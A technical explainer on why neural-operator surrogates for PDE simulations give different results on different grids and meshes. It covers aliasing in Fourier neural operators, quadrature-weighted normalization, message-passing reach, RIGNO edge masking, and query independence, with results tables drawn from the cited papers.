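Aliasing occurs when a coarse grid makes a high frequency look like a lower one. The data may already contain aliasing, but a network can also create it internally, even from an input that the grid represents perfectly.

### Sampling and the Nyquist limit

Place N evenly spaced points on an interval of length 1, at x = j/N for j from 0 to N − 1. The wave cos(2πkx) completes k cycles over the interval, so its frequency is k. On 16 points, a wave of frequency 11 takes the values cos(2π·11j/16). Replacing 11 by 11 − 16 = −5 changes each angle by a whole number of turns, which leaves the cosine unchanged:

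cos(2π·11j/16) = cos(2π·(−5)j/16) = cos(2π·5j/16)

The waves of frequency 11 and 5 therefore have identical values at all 16 points. No program that receives only those values, whether a solver or a surrogate, can tell the two waves apart.

A grid of N points can't distinguish frequency k from the remainder of k divided by N. If that remainder is above N/2, the wave appears at N minus the remainder. The frequency N/2 is the Nyquist limit, which is 8 for 16 points and 16 for 32 points. If all the frequencies in a field are below this limit, the samples determine the field exactly.

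A common way to make coarse training data is to keep every second or fourth point of a fine simulation. This can introduce aliasing before the network is involved. If a field on 32 points contains a wave of frequency 11, dropping every other point turns it into a wave of frequency 5. Filtering out the high frequencies first prevents the false wave but also removes the real one from the data.

### How a network creates new frequencies

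After most of its layers, a network applies a nonlinear function, called an activation function, to the value at each point. Squaring is a simple example:

cos²(2π·6x) = ½ + ½ cos(2π·12x)

The input has frequency 6, which both 16 and 32 points can represent, but its square has frequency 12. Suppose a small network squares its input and then removes all frequencies above 5:

| Grid | Nyquist limit | Frequency 12 appears as | Output after the filter |
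|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 8 | 4 | ½ + ½ cos(2π·4x) |
| 32 points | 16 | 12 | ½ |

With the same weights and the same input, the model's output oscillates between 0 and 1 on the coarse grid but is constant on the fine grid.

The squared values agree at every point the two grids share, so squaring alone causes no discrepancy. The outputs differ only when a later layer combines values from the whole grid, as the filter does here. *Spectral Neural Operators* (Fanaskov and Oseledets, 2022) points out that networks that treat each point separately avoid this problem.

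Their worst case applies ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, to a wave of amplitude 1 at the highest frequency the grid can represent. The result is the sum of a constant 1/π, the original wave at half its height and a series of higher frequencies that the grid can't represent. Its mean square is 1/4. The constant and the original wave contribute 1/π² + 1/8, or about 0.226, and the higher frequencies contribute the remaining 0.024. The root-mean-square size of those higher frequencies is therefore √(0.024/0.25), or about 31%, of that of the whole result. Real fields usually have much less of their content near the highest frequency, so the distortion should be milder.

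### The Fourier neural operator step by step

Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, introduced the network at the center of this debate. It processes a field in these steps:

1. A small network P turns the input at each point into a longer list of numbers, called channels.
2. A fast Fourier transform splits each channel into waves.
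3. The layer keeps only the lowest frequencies, up to a chosen cutoff. For each one, it multiplies the list of channel coefficients by a learned matrix R(k), and it sets all the other coefficients to zero.
4. An inverse transform turns the waves back into values on the grid.
5. The layer adds a second version of its input, obtained by multiplying the channels at each point by a learned matrix W, and applies an activation function σ.
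6. After four layers of this kind (steps 2 to 5), another small network, Q, turns the channels at each point into the output.

If v is the field entering a layer and F is the Fourier transform, the layer computes

σ(W v(x) + F⁻¹(R · F v)(x))

The network can run on a grid of any size with the same learned weights because none of them depend on the grid. P, W and Q act on one point at a time, and R(k) applies to the wave with k cycles across the domain, however many points sample it.

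The Fourier coefficients that R(k) multiplies depend on the grid. The transform uses only sampled values, so the coefficient for frequency 4 on a 16-point grid also includes any content at frequencies 12 and 20. The activation function keeps producing such frequencies, even if the input had none. The transform also treats the field as periodic, so users often pad fields that aren't. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* notes that a fixed number of padding points covers different physical lengths on different grids. Ten extra points lengthen an 85-point grid by 12% but a 211-point grid by 5%.

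Fanaskov and Oseledets explain that a network trained on a single grid can learn weights that offset the aliasing on that grid. On a finer grid the aliasing disappears, but the correction remains and biases the output, as in the earlier example of the surrogate that learned to compensate for a coarse sum.

In one experiment, Fourier neural operators were trained on 21-point grids with input frequencies up to 10, the highest that 21 points can represent. On finer grids, the error roughly doubled for a network that had learned to integrate and rose about fivefold for one that had learned to differentiate. This fits the aliasing explanation, because integration shrinks high frequencies and differentiation amplifies them. In another comparison for differentiation, the network's outputs on two grids, one twice as fine as the other, differed on average by about 25% of their size. Training on a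 finer grid reduced the discrepancy.

### The claim of zero-shot super-resolution

In their 2020 paper, Li and colleagues presented grid independence as a main advantage of the design. They trained the network on turbulent flows with 64 × 64 points and 20 time steps, then ran it without retraining on 256 × 256 points and 80 time steps. They described it as the first machine-learning method to model turbulent flows successfully with zero-shot super-resolution, and wrote that its error was consistent at any resolution.

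In *Discretization-Invariance?*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) call it a long-standing misconception that a Fourier neural operator can switch resolution without losing accuracy. Their discretization mismatch error is a form of variation error measured between two samplings of the same function. Their analysis suggests that this error grows as the finer grid is refined further and may accumulate from layer to layer.

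Super-resolution also combines two tasks. If 21 points capture everything in a field, sampling it at 100 points adds no information, and the surrogate only has to give the same answer as before. If the finer grid reveals detail missing from the training data, the surrogate has to predict the effects of that detail. A test that only switches to finer data can't show which task the surrogate failed.

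### Separating sampling rate from frequency content

Sakarvadia and colleagues designed experiments to separate the two tasks. They used Darcy flow and turbulent Navier–Stokes flow in two dimensions, and the Burgers equation in one. In each experiment, they trained several Fourier neural operators, each on one version of the data, and tested each on every version.

| Data | Points per direction | Highest frequency when only the grid changes | Highest frequencies when only the content changes |
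|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy | 16, 32, 64, 128 | 8 | 8, 16, 32, 64 (on 128 points) |
| Burgers | 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 64 | 64, 128, 256, 512 (on 1,024 points) |
| Navier–Stokes | 64, 128, 255, 510 | 32 | 8, 16, 32, 255 (on 510 points) |

Sakarvadia and colleagues filtered the finest data before sampling it on each grid, so that only the sampling rate changed. For Darcy flow, the filtered data contained frequencies only up to 8, which even the 16-point grid can represent. The networks still produced content above frequency 8, although neither the training data nor the test data had any. The same happened above the corresponding limits for the other two equations.

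This experiment is the closest to a pure representation change, since all the grids describe the same filtered field. But it's hard to tell from the spectra how much the failure would matter in practice, because Sakarvadia and colleagues divide the error at each frequency by the unfiltered solution's energy at that frequency. Darcy solutions are smooth and have little energy at high frequencies, so even a small error there can look large.

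They then kept the finest grid and changed the filter. For example, they trained a network on Darcy data with frequencies up to 8 and also tested it on data with frequencies up to 16, 32 and 64. The error rose sharply at high frequencies and grew as the test filter moved further from the training filter. Networks trained on data with more fine detail also predicted false detail when the test data had none. Changing the filter changes the physical input as well as the numbers that represent it, so a failure reflects missing training examples rather than sensitivity to representation. As in Subedi and Tewari's impossibility theorem, the training data may not contain the necessary information.

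Finally, they changed both at once, as in ordinary super-resolution, and also tested coarser grids. They summarize the variation in loss across test resolutions as about 1× for Darcy, 2× for Burgers and 10× for Navier–Stokes. The Darcy figure seems too low, judging by their own results from three training runs. These are the mean squared errors, in units of 0.0001:

| Trained on | Tested on 16 | Tested on 32 | Tested on 64 | Tested on 128 |
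|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 points | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64 points | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128 points | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Every network had its lowest error on the grid it was trained on, and its highest error was 2.8 to 6.7 times that. Moving a network trained on 128 points to 64 raised its error by only about a fifth, whereas moving one trained on 16 points to 32 nearly doubled it. This fits the earlier argument that networks trained on fine grids transfer better. For Navier–Stokes flow, where the surrogate repeatedly uses its own predictions as inputs, the high-frequency artifacts also grew over time.

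### A software fault and what remains without it

*Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, a guide co-written by Anima Anandkumar, who also worked on the paper that introduced these operators, disputes the conclusions drawn from these experiments. It attributes the most visible artifacts, stripes across the predicted fields, to a software fault in the inverse Fourier transform. The fault appeared on certain graphics processors, particularly when the number of grid points was a power of two. The guide also objects that Sakarvadia and colleagues used no padding and kept slightly too many frequencies for the coarse training grid.

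In the guide, networks trained on 16 × 16 points make predictions without stripes on 128 × 128 points after the software is corrected and these settings are changed. According to the guide, Sakarvadia and colleagues reran their code with the correction and acknowledged that the predictions improved, but did not change their claims.

The fault probably doesn't explain all the errors. When Sakarvadia and colleagues repeated the Darcy test on five other processors, the errors varied widely, but the predicted spectra departed from the correct ones above frequency 8 on all the hardware, including an ordinary AMD processor. Two of the Navier–Stokes grids, with 255 and 510 points, aren't powers of two either. The number of frequencies can't fully explain the errors, because networks trained on 128 points still produced false high frequencies when they kept as few as 8 modes.

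However, 8 is also the highest frequency that a 16-point training grid can represent. Errors above that frequency may reflect detail that the network could not learn from the training grid, rather than aliasing. The guide reports that high-frequency discrepancies remain after its corrections.

The stripes are therefore poor evidence against the architecture, and the error table may overstate the problem. The experiments don't establish the broad claim that these networks can't predict accurately at new resolutions, but a user still has no reason to assume that the error will stay the same on a new grid. Fanaskov and Oseledets found the bias years earlier, with a training grid of 21 points, which isn't a power of two.

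### Limiting aliasing inside the network

One way to reduce aliasing is for the layer to keep only frequencies below N/4. Squaring doubles the highest frequency, so the squares then stay below the Nyquist limit of N/2. On a 16-point grid, this means keeping frequencies up to 3. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* recommends this limit or a lower one for anyone who plans to use finer grids. Aliasing can still occur because the matrix W lets higher frequencies bypass the filter, and activation functions other than squaring can produce frequencies more than double the highest input frequency.

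Another remedy is to apply the activation function on a finer temporary grid. In the squaring example, the network would interpolate its 16 values to 32 points, square them, remove the wave of frequency 12 and return to 16 points. This prevents the false wave of frequency 4 but requires more computation. Sakarvadia and colleagues added such activations to the Fourier neural operator and found that it still failed all their Darcy tests. They concluded that the errors come from unfamiliar data as well as the activation function. Removing aliasing inside the network doesn't prepare it for frequencies that were absent from its training data.

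### Physics-based losses

The governing equations could supply some of the missing information. A physics-based loss penalizes predictions that violate the equations, in addition to the usual penalty for differing from the solver:

loss = (1 − w) · data loss + w · physics loss

Sakarvadia and colleagues tried physics loss weights of w = 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 on all three equations. Test error was always lowest at w = 0 and increased with the weight. Even w = 0.1 generally made the predicted spectra less accurate on new grids, and some networks no longer fitted their training data. They suggest that the combined loss is harder to minimize.

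These results count against adding a physics loss as a simple fix. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* describes a more promising version, in which the model trains on coarse solver data while the equations are checked on a finer grid. The equations then constrain the detail that the coarse data don't determine, without any fine solver output. The model may still be difficult to train, and the method requires known equations, which Gao and colleagues point out aren't always available.

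### Band-limited models

A band-limited model works with a fixed range of frequencies, whatever grid the user supplies. The convolutional neural operator interpolates every input to its training grid, makes its prediction there and interpolates the result back. It also applies its activation functions on a finer temporary grid. Gao and colleagues' CROP (Cross-Resolution Operator-learning Pipeline) converts the input to a band-limited representation of fixed size, passes that to any suitable network and converts the output back to the required grid.

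If two grids both resolve the input, the inner network receives the same numbers from each, so its predictions should agree almost exactly. This solves the problem for users who want the same answer from different samplings of one field.

The convolutional neural operator and CROP both reproduce fine detail poorly. Sakarvadia and colleagues trained both models on 16-point Darcy data and tested them on up to 128 points. The convolutional neural operator's spectrum matched the correct one up to frequency 8, then dropped sharply, as its design requires. CROP also fitted the low frequencies well but fitted the high ones poorly.

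Both band-limited models had higher average losses across resolutions than the plain Fourier neural operator on Darcy data, but lower losses on Navier–Stokes data, because most of the energy there was at low frequencies. Both still missed the fine detail, which a low total error can hide. Liu-Schiaffini, Berner and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Operators with Localized Integral and Differential Kernels*, raise the related objection that reducing a fine input to the training grid can discard information that affects the solution.

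A model can also be free of aliasing and still fail on unfamiliar frequencies. Fanaskov and Oseledets built a spectral neural operator that maps a fixed list of wave coefficients to another such list, so it never aliases. They trained it and a Fourier neural operator to integrate functions with frequencies from 15 to 25, then lowered the frequencies of the test functions:

| Test frequencies | Fourier neural operator, relative error | Spectral neural operator, relative error |
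|---|---|---|
| 15 to 25 | 12% | 2.1% |
| 10 to 20 | 61% | 66% |
| 5 to 15 | 100% | 110% |

Integration simply divides each wave's height by a multiple of its frequency, but neither network learned this rule. The new frequencies were lower than those in training, so a coarse grid can't have caused the failure. Sakarvadia and colleagues propose training on several resolutions at once, which adds examples of the missing frequencies to the data.

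### When the grid cannot resolve the input

No change to the network can recover information about the input that the samples don't contain. Bendahi, Fradin and colleagues (2026) isolated this limit in *Stability and Discretization Error of State Space Model Neural Operators* by using a state-space neural operator with fixed random weights, so that training could not affect the result. This operator resembles a Fourier neural operator, but it combines values from different places using waves that fade with distance and have adjustable frequencies.

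Bendahi and colleagues ran the network on sine waves of frequency 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 with random phases, using grids of 16 to 1,024 points. They compared each output with the same network's output on a very fine grid. For frequencies 4 and 8, the difference shrank steadily as the grid became finer. For 64 and 128, it stayed large and nearly flat across several coarse grids, and began to fall only once the grid had about two points per cycle, or about 256 points for frequency 128.

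Aliasing explains why the error is so flat. All the frequencies and grid sizes in the test are powers of two. A wave of frequency 128 completes a whole number of cycles between neighboring points on a grid of 16, 32, 64 or 128 points, so it has the same value at every point. The network therefore receives the same constant field from all four grids, and a solver that received only these samples would fail too.

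Once the grid resolves the input, the activation function affects how quickly the remaining error falls. In tests with random fields, Bendahi and colleagues found that smoother inputs gave smaller errors, but with ReLU the improvement eventually stopped. ReLU creates a corner wherever the field crosses zero, and a corner contains high frequencies whose amplitude falls only slowly as frequency increases. GELU, which is smooth, doesn't have this limit.

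As the grid is refined, a trained network's predictions can converge almost like those of a second-order solver. Bendahi and colleagues trained state-space operators with 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers on the Burgers equation, then gave them coarser versions of the test inputs. Each doubling of the number of points, from 16 up to 1,024, cut the difference from the full-resolution prediction to about a quarter, and the number of layers had little effect. This measures agreement between the network's own predictions, not accuracy. The networks were trained on the finest grid, so the test doesn't cover a network that has learned to compensate for aliasing on a coarse grid and is then used on a finer one.

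## Averages, neighborhoods and grid cells that depend on the points

Even when a field is smooth enough for aliasing to be negligible, a surrogate's prediction may depend on where the mesh points lie. Three common operations can cause this: averaging over points, passing messages between neighbors, and assigning points to neighbors or grid cells.

### Plain averages

Suppose a layer must compute the mean of x² between 0 and 1, which is 1/3. A plain mean of the values at evenly spaced points, including both ends, gives every point equal weight. The trapezoidal rule, a standard method for approximating integrals, gives the two end points half as much weight because each represents half as much of the interval.

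| Points | Plain mean | Error | Trapezoidal rule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.042 | 0.344 | 0.010 |
| 9 | 0.354 | 0.021 | 0.336 | 0.003 |

The plain mean converges at first order, so its error only halves at each step, while the trapezoidal rule converges at second order.

On an uneven mesh, the plain mean may not converge to the right value as points are added. For example, a field that is 0 on the left half of a domain and 1 on the right half has a true mean of 0.5. With 90 points in the left half and 10 in the right, the plain mean is 0.1. With 900 and 100 points it is still 0.1, and with the proportions reversed it is 0.9. A network that uses plain means can therefore approach different limits depending on how the mesh is refined, which violates the strict definition of discretization invariance. The remedy is to weight each point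 by the length, area or volume it represents. Numerical analysts call these quadrature weights.

Surrogates compute averages in several places:

- Normalization layers keep the numbers inside a network in a convenient range. They replace each value x by γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since μ and σ² are usually plain averages, adding points in one corner of the mesh changes the layer's output everywhere.
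- Pooling combines the information from all the points into one list, often by averaging. If a surrogate predicts a car's drag this way, a finer mesh on the mirrors gives the mirrors more influence.
- Attention computes Σ exp(s_i) v_i / Σ exp(s_i), where v_i is the information from point i and s_i is a score for its relevance. If all the scores are equal, this is the plain mean. Replacing one point with two identical copies doubles its weight relative to every other point. Multiplying each exp(s_i) by the area that point i represents corrects this.

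### QuadNorm

In *QuadNorm*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026) add quadrature weights to normalization layers. They use trapezoidal weights on regular grids that include the boundary, and cell areas or volumes on irregular meshes. For smooth fields on two regular grids with spacings h and h′, they prove that the outputs of a QuadNorm layer differ by O(h² + h′²), whereas plain means can differ by O(h + h′). In their example of an irregular mesh with many points near the boundary, where the field is weak, the true average is 0.417 and the plain mean is 0.171. The example does not measure the effect on a trained surrogate's predictions.

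The main test used Fourier neural operators trained on Darcy flow on a 32 × 32 grid. On that grid, a plain mean gives the edge points 12% of the total weight, compared with 1.6% on a 256 × 256 grid. Both figures are about twice the share of the area that the edge points represent. The table shows the relative L2 error, averaged over ten training runs. LayerNorm computes one mean and variance over all points and channels, while InstanceNorm computes them separately for each channel. BlendQuadNorm is LayerNorm with a mixture of 30% plain and 70% quadrature weights.

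| Normalization | 32² (training grid) | 64² | 128² | 256² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.49% | 7.90% | 11.15% | 12.76% |
| LayerNorm | 3.26% | 6.87% | 9.62% | 10.99% |
| InstanceNorm | 4.27% | 7.77% | 10.49% | 11.87% |
| QuadNorm | 4.35% | 5.61% | 6.60% | 7.10% |
| BlendQuadNorm | 3.27% | 6.63% | 9.24% | 10.54% |

On the finest grid, the error was 7.10% with QuadNorm and 10.99% with LayerNorm, but QuadNorm was a third less accurate on the training grid, so it is worth using here only if the grid will change. QuadNorm also helped when networks trained on 128² points were tested on 32², where the error was 5.91%, compared with 10.16% for LayerNorm.

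The reason QuadNorm helps is less clear. In a separate test from 64² to 256² points, the error rose by 2.82 percentage points without normalization layers, 2.71 with LayerNorm and 0.64 with QuadNorm. The network without normalization layers doesn't compute these averages, so LayerNorm's plain averages can't be the main cause of the degradation, and QuadNorm must be offsetting some other effect of the grid. Kim and colleagues call this overcompensation.

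Quadrature weights alone aren't enough either. BlendQuadNorm uses mostly quadrature weighting but did only slightly better than LayerNorm. In a test from 32² to 421² points, a version with 90% quadrature weighting had an error of 11.85%, compared with 11.83% for LayerNorm and 6.81% for QuadNorm. On the training grid, QuadNorm's error is close to InstanceNorm's, which suggests that in these tests QuadNorm, like InstanceNorm, treats each channel separately. But InstanceNorm also transferred poorly, so QuadNorm's gain seems to require both quadrature weights and separate channels.

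Kim and colleagues also argue that QuadNorm's advantage grows with depth. LayerNorm lost 2.9 times as much accuracy as QuadNorm with four layers, and 4.7 times as much with eight. However, they trained the four-layer networks on 32² points and the eight-layer ones on 64². In the separate test of networks trained on 64² points, apparently with four layers, the ratio was 4.2, so most of the increase may come from the training grid.

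The results were better for Transolver, a transformer for irregular geometries. Between 64² and 256² points, its error on Darcy flow rose from 4.62% to 6.38% with LayerNorm, but only from 4.24% to 4.46% with QuadNorm. In other cases QuadNorm made no difference or did harm:

- On a periodic grid, every point represents the same area, so the correct quadrature weights are the plain ones. Halving the weight of the edge points would introduce an error. Kim and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure of QuadNorm in a Fourier neural operator for periodic Navier–Stokes flow.
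- For flow in a closed cavity, they trained another transformer on 32² points and tested it on 128². The error was 6.22% with QuadNorm, 5.41% with LayerNorm and 3.38% without normalization.
- On the Helmholtz equation, the same type of transformer had an error of 8.56% with QuadNorm and 6.68% with LayerNorm when the grid was twice as fine as in training.
- For an eight-layer Fourier neural operator moved from 64² to 128² points, the errors were practically equal, at 3.90% and 3.89%.

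### Neighborhoods that shrink with the mesh

Information travels one edge per message-passing step, so 15 steps over edges of length 0.02 carry it at most 0.30. If a finer mesh halves the edge length, the reach falls to 0.15, and a wall 0.2 away from a node can no longer affect the prediction there, as it could on the coarse mesh. Restoring the reach takes 30 steps. In two dimensions the finer mesh also has about four times as many nodes, so the computation grows about eightfold.

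Defining neighbors differently doesn't remove the problem. If each node receives messages from its six nearest points, its neighborhood still shrinks as the mesh becomes finer. If it receives messages from every point within a fixed distance, the neighborhood stays the same size, but halving the spacing in two dimensions puts four times as many points in it, so the sum of the messages grows about fourfold. Averaging the messages prevents this growth but gives more weight to the side where the points are denser.

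Fortunato, Pfaff and colleagues identified the shrinking reach as a limit on accuracy in *MultiScale MeshGraphNets* (2022). They trained MeshGraphNets on 1,000 simulations of flow past a cylinder, with meshes of about a hundred to tens of thousands of nodes. They then tested its one-step predictions on meshes whose shortest edges ranged from 0.01 down to 0.001, and measured the error against the solver's result on the finest mesh. As the mesh became finer, the solver's error kept falling, while the network's error fell at first and then leveled off.

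Unfamiliar resolutions probably don't explain why the error levels off, because the training set covered a wide range of resolutions. Raising the number of steps from 15 to 25 also moved the leveling-off point to finer meshes, as expected if reach were the limit. The error still didn't converge, and 25 steps was the most Fortunato and colleagues could train on one graphics processor.

More accurate training data didn't remove the limit. In another experiment, the training data came from running the solver on a fine mesh and interpolating its results onto the coarser training meshes. The network then made more accurate one-step predictions than the solver did on the same coarse mesh, but it became less accurate than the solver once the shortest edges were below 0.0016.

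The remedy was a second mesh with a shortest edge of 0.01, whatever the resolution of the input. The network passes messages on the fine mesh, transfers the information to the coarse one, passes messages there and transfers the result back. Eleven message-passing steps over coarse edges of 0.01 cover 0.11, whereas 15 steps over fine edges of 0.001 cover only 0.015. With 12 of its 25 steps on the coarse mesh, the network's error closely followed the solver's as the mesh became finer. Over many time steps, the coarse mesh reduced the accumulated error but didn't stop it from growing.

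### RIGNO and the dominant nodes

Mousavi, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *RIGNO*, propose another reason why graph networks are sensitive to resolution, which they consider a primary cause. On a fine mesh, many of a node's neighbors carry nearly the same information, so a network may learn to rely on a few of them and ignore the rest. Those few may not exist on a mesh with different points.

Their network, RIGNO (Region Interaction Graph Neural Operator), does most of its work on a coarser regional mesh:

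1. It chooses a quarter of the input points at random as regional nodes and joins them into triangles.
2. It draws a circle around each regional node. The radius is the largest distance from the node to the center of any triangle it belongs to, which is meant to make the circles cover the whole domain.
3. Each regional node averages messages from the input points inside its circle.
4. The regional nodes exchange messages for 12 or 18 rounds. Besides the triangle edges, they use longer edges that join smaller and smaller random subsets of the nodes.
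5. Each output point averages messages from the regional nodes whose circles contain it. The circles are twice as large in this step, so that most points receive information from several nodes.

In one test, adding the longer edges reduced the error from 17.10% with triangle edges alone to 3.75% with four levels of edges, and increased the running time by only 14%. This fits Fortunato and colleagues' finding that reach limits accuracy.

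A random quarter of a finer input would give a finer regional mesh, with edges again shorter than in training. Mousavi and colleagues therefore propose taking a smaller share of a fine input, which keeps the regional mesh at its training resolution. For a coarse input, they add regional nodes at the centers of randomly chosen triangles. When the input mesh is the same throughout training, they also choose new regional nodes before each pass through the data, so that the network can't adapt to one set.

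Edge masking addresses the dominant nodes more directly. During training, RIGNO ignores each edge with 50% probability, choosing again at random for each message-passing step. The network can't rely on any one neighbor, so it has to learn to use the others. Because nodes average their messages instead of adding them, losing half the edges doesn't change the typical size of the result. Masking also halves the computation.

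Mousavi and colleagues tested both ideas on a two-dimensional incompressible flow with randomly placed points. They give the training resolution as 42² points in the text but 64² in a caption. Without masking, RIGNO stayed accurate on finer inputs but became less accurate on coarser ones. Masking considerably reduced that drop in accuracy. They ran a similar test on MeshGraphNets, which has no regional mesh. Without masking, its errors were very large at every resolution except the training one. With masking, its error was 30.36% at the training resolution and 55.16% at four times that resolution.

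These results are consistent with the claim about dominant nodes but don't establish it, because the tests don't show which neighbors the networks relied on. Masking also varies the number of neighbors each node has during training, which could by itself help when the mesh density changes. Masking was clearly not enough for MeshGraphNets. Its shrinking reach may explain the remaining error, since the model has neither a coarse mesh nor long edges.

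The resolution tests don't cover uneven meshes either. They drew points at random from a regular grid, so the density was about the same everywhere. RIGNO gives every neighbor equal weight in its averages, and its regional nodes are denser where the input points are denser, so it could still be sensitive to a mesh that is finer in some places than in others. On a dataset of airfoils with uneven meshes, RIGNO's error was 1.0%, compared with 10.1% for MeshGraphNets, but the training and test meshes were of the same kind.

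Masking can also be left on after training, so that each run gives a slightly different prediction. Mousavi and colleagues found that these predictions varied most in largely the same places where the error was largest. This variation can be used to flag possible errors without running a solver, as can disagreement between rotated copies of a molecule.

### Points that change neighbors or cells

Vertex jitter can also abruptly change which points a network treats as neighbors. Suppose a node at position 0 receives information only from its nearest neighbor, and the candidates are at 0.100 and −0.101. Moving the first candidate to 0.102 switches the link to the second.

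Triangulations can change abruptly in the same way. RIGNO uses Delaunay triangulation, a common method that chooses triangles whose circumscribed circles have no other points inside. The four corners of a square all lie on one circle, so either diagonal is allowed, and a tiny shift in the points can switch the diagonal. On a fine enough mesh, this switch changes a solver's answer only slightly, but it may change a trained network's prediction much more.

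Surrogates that first convert scattered points to a regular grid face a similar problem. If the conversion counts the points in each 0.1-wide cell, moving a point from 0.199 to 0.201 lowers one count by 1 and raises the next by 1. Hosseinmardi and Bostanabad (2025), in *Learning Mappings in Mesh-based Simulations*, avoid this jump by splitting each point's weight among the surrounding grid vertices, with more going to closer ones. In one dimension, a point at 0.199 contributes 0.99 to the vertex at 0.2 and 0.01 to the one at 0.1. At 0.201, it still contributes 0.99 to the vertex at 0.2, and the other 0.01 goes to the one at 0.3.

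This encoding also preserves more information about where the points are than counting does. Hosseinmardi and Bostanabad estimate that it keeps 85%, compared with about 35% for counting, for 2,000 points on a 128 × 128 grid. But the exact position of a mesh node is partly an accident of meshing, which a surrogate should ignore. The encoded values also add up to the number of points, so a mesh with twice as many nodes gives the network inputs that are twice as large on average, even if the shape is the same.

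Hosseinmardi and Bostanabad tested the effect of coordinate noise on a benchmark in hyperelasticity, the mechanics of rubber-like materials. A square sheet with an irregular hole is clamped at the bottom and pulled at the top, and the surrogate predicts the stress at 972 nodes. The sheet's sides have length 1, so neighboring nodes are typically about 0.03 apart. The noise moved the nodes by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.0025 to 0.01. Their convolutional network with a 256 × 256 grid remained the most accurate model at every noise level, but the error of the 64 × 64 version grew more slowly as the noise increased.

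They point out that at a noise level of 0.0075, about half the points leave their original cell on the coarse grid, compared with nearly 95% on the fine one. Their encoding changes smoothly as a point crosses a cell boundary, so how far the point moves relative to the cell width probably matters more than whether it crosses a boundary. A shift of 0.0075 is about half a cell on the coarse grid, so the point still contributes to some of the same vertices. On the fine grid it is nearly two cells, so the point usually contributes to entirely different vertices.

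However, Hosseinmardi and Bostanabad added the noise to the training coordinates and measured the error on clean test meshes, so the experiment shows how well training copes with corrupted data, not how much a finished surrogate's prediction changes when someone moves the nodes. The noise also changed more than the representation. If the stress values stayed the same while the nodes moved, the network learned correct stresses at the wrong places. Moving the nodes around the hole also changed the hole's apparent shape, and with it the true stress. Results at different noise levels aren't strictly comparable either, because the number of training passes was halved whenever the noise caused significant overfitting.

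Mousavi and colleagues added noise to the input values when using a trained surrogate, but not to the coordinates. To test jitter directly, one could train a surrogate on clean meshes, then move only the nodes inside the material, leaving those on the hole and the outer boundary in place. The sheet and the load would stay the same, and one could interpolate the correct stress at the new positions from the solver's result. Repeating the test with progressively smaller movements would help distinguish smooth sensitivity from jumps. A smooth change in the prediction shrinks with the movement, whereas a change caused by a switched link becomes rarer but not necessarily smaller.

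## Surrogates that take the simulation mesh as input

Engineers and meshing programs place nodes closer together where the flow is likely to change quickly, such as next to a surface or in the wake behind a car, although the exact position of any one node may be arbitrary. A surrogate that takes this mesh as input therefore receives the shape and also information about roughly where the flow changes quickly.

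### How a mesh can contain the answer

Suppose a quantity rises from 0 at one end of a line to 1 at the other, mostly in a steep front whose position varies from case to case. An adaptive solver places 101 points so that the quantity rises by 0.01 between neighbors, which crowds most of them into the front. A network can then predict the value at any point by counting the points to its left and dividing by 100. This rule is exact on every training mesh and involves no physics. On 101 evenly spaced points, however, the rule predicts 0.3 at position 0.3 wherever the front is. The correct value there is nearly 1 if the front is at 0.2 and nearly 0 if it is at 0.8.

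Real meshes follow the flow much more loosely, and some reveal more about the solution than others. *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (Alkin, Kurle and colleagues, 2025) describes two datasets from the simulation company Luminary Cloud that differ in this way. For SHIFT-SUV, a set of simulated flows around cars, engineers specified regions of fine mesh around the body and its wake. These regions follow from the car's shape and the engineers' rules, so a surrogate could in principle infer them from the shape alone.

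For SHIFT-Wing, a set of aircraft with varying wings, the solver computes the flow on a mesh, refines the mesh where the flow changes sharply, and repeats. At Mach 0.85 the wings produce shocks, and the final mesh has fine cells along them. The positions of the mesh points therefore contain part of the solver's result, and nobody can obtain such a mesh for a new wing without running the solver.

A network can use the density of the mesh only if the mesh points influence one another's predictions. Three transformers in this field let them do so:

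- Transolver sorts the points into learned groups, lets the groups exchange information and passes the results back to the points.
- GNOT (General Neural Operator Transformer) applies attention among all the points where the user wants a value.
- AB-UPT, in its original form, draws its anchor points at random from the simulation mesh, so they are densest where the mesh is densest.

In all three, crowded regions can carry extra weight, as they do in plain averages.

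*SMART* (Hagnberger and Niepert, 2026) measures how much the errors of these models grow when the mesh changes. Its explanation, that the models rely on the structure of the mesh, is partly an inference. A network might have learned to use mesh density as a clue to the flow, or it might fail because an unfamiliar set of points makes its attention layers produce values unlike those seen in training, even if density never gave it useful information. One could distinguish these explanations by moving the fine region of a car's mesh to one side and checking whether the predicted wake moves with it.

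### Query independence

A surrogate is query-independent if its prediction at one point doesn't depend on which other points the user asks about. Let G be the geometry and P any set of query points whose j-th member is p. The requirement is

f(p, G) = f(P, G)_j

so asking about p alone gives the same answer as asking about p together with a million other points. A physical flow has this property, since measuring the pressure on a car's roof doesn't depend on whether someone also wants to know the pressure on its door.

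The prediction at one query point should not depend on which other points the user queries. Self-attention among query points violates this requirement. Suppose two query points carry the values 2 and 4, and attention weights all points equally. Each point receives the average, 3. If the user adds a third point with the value 9, the average becomes 5, and the predictions at the first two points change. Message passing between query points and normalization layers that average over them have the same effect.

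Cross-attention to a fixed encoding of the geometry keeps the output at each query point independent of the other query points. The network first turns the geometry into a fixed number of tokens, each a list of numbers. Each query point then takes a weighted average over these tokens alone. Layers that process each query point separately also preserve independence. The queries must not alter the tokens, because they could then affect one another through them.

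Hagnberger and Niepert measured the effect of breaking query independence, the rule that a model's prediction at one point should not depend on which other points are queried. They tested models on simple car shapes with the same 3,682 surface points each time, first with about 16,000 points in the surrounding air and then with all 29,498. Transolver's error in surface pressure rose from 8.5% to 9.6%, and GNOT's rose from 11.3% to 13.1%. The error of SMART, which is query-independent, stayed at 6.77%.

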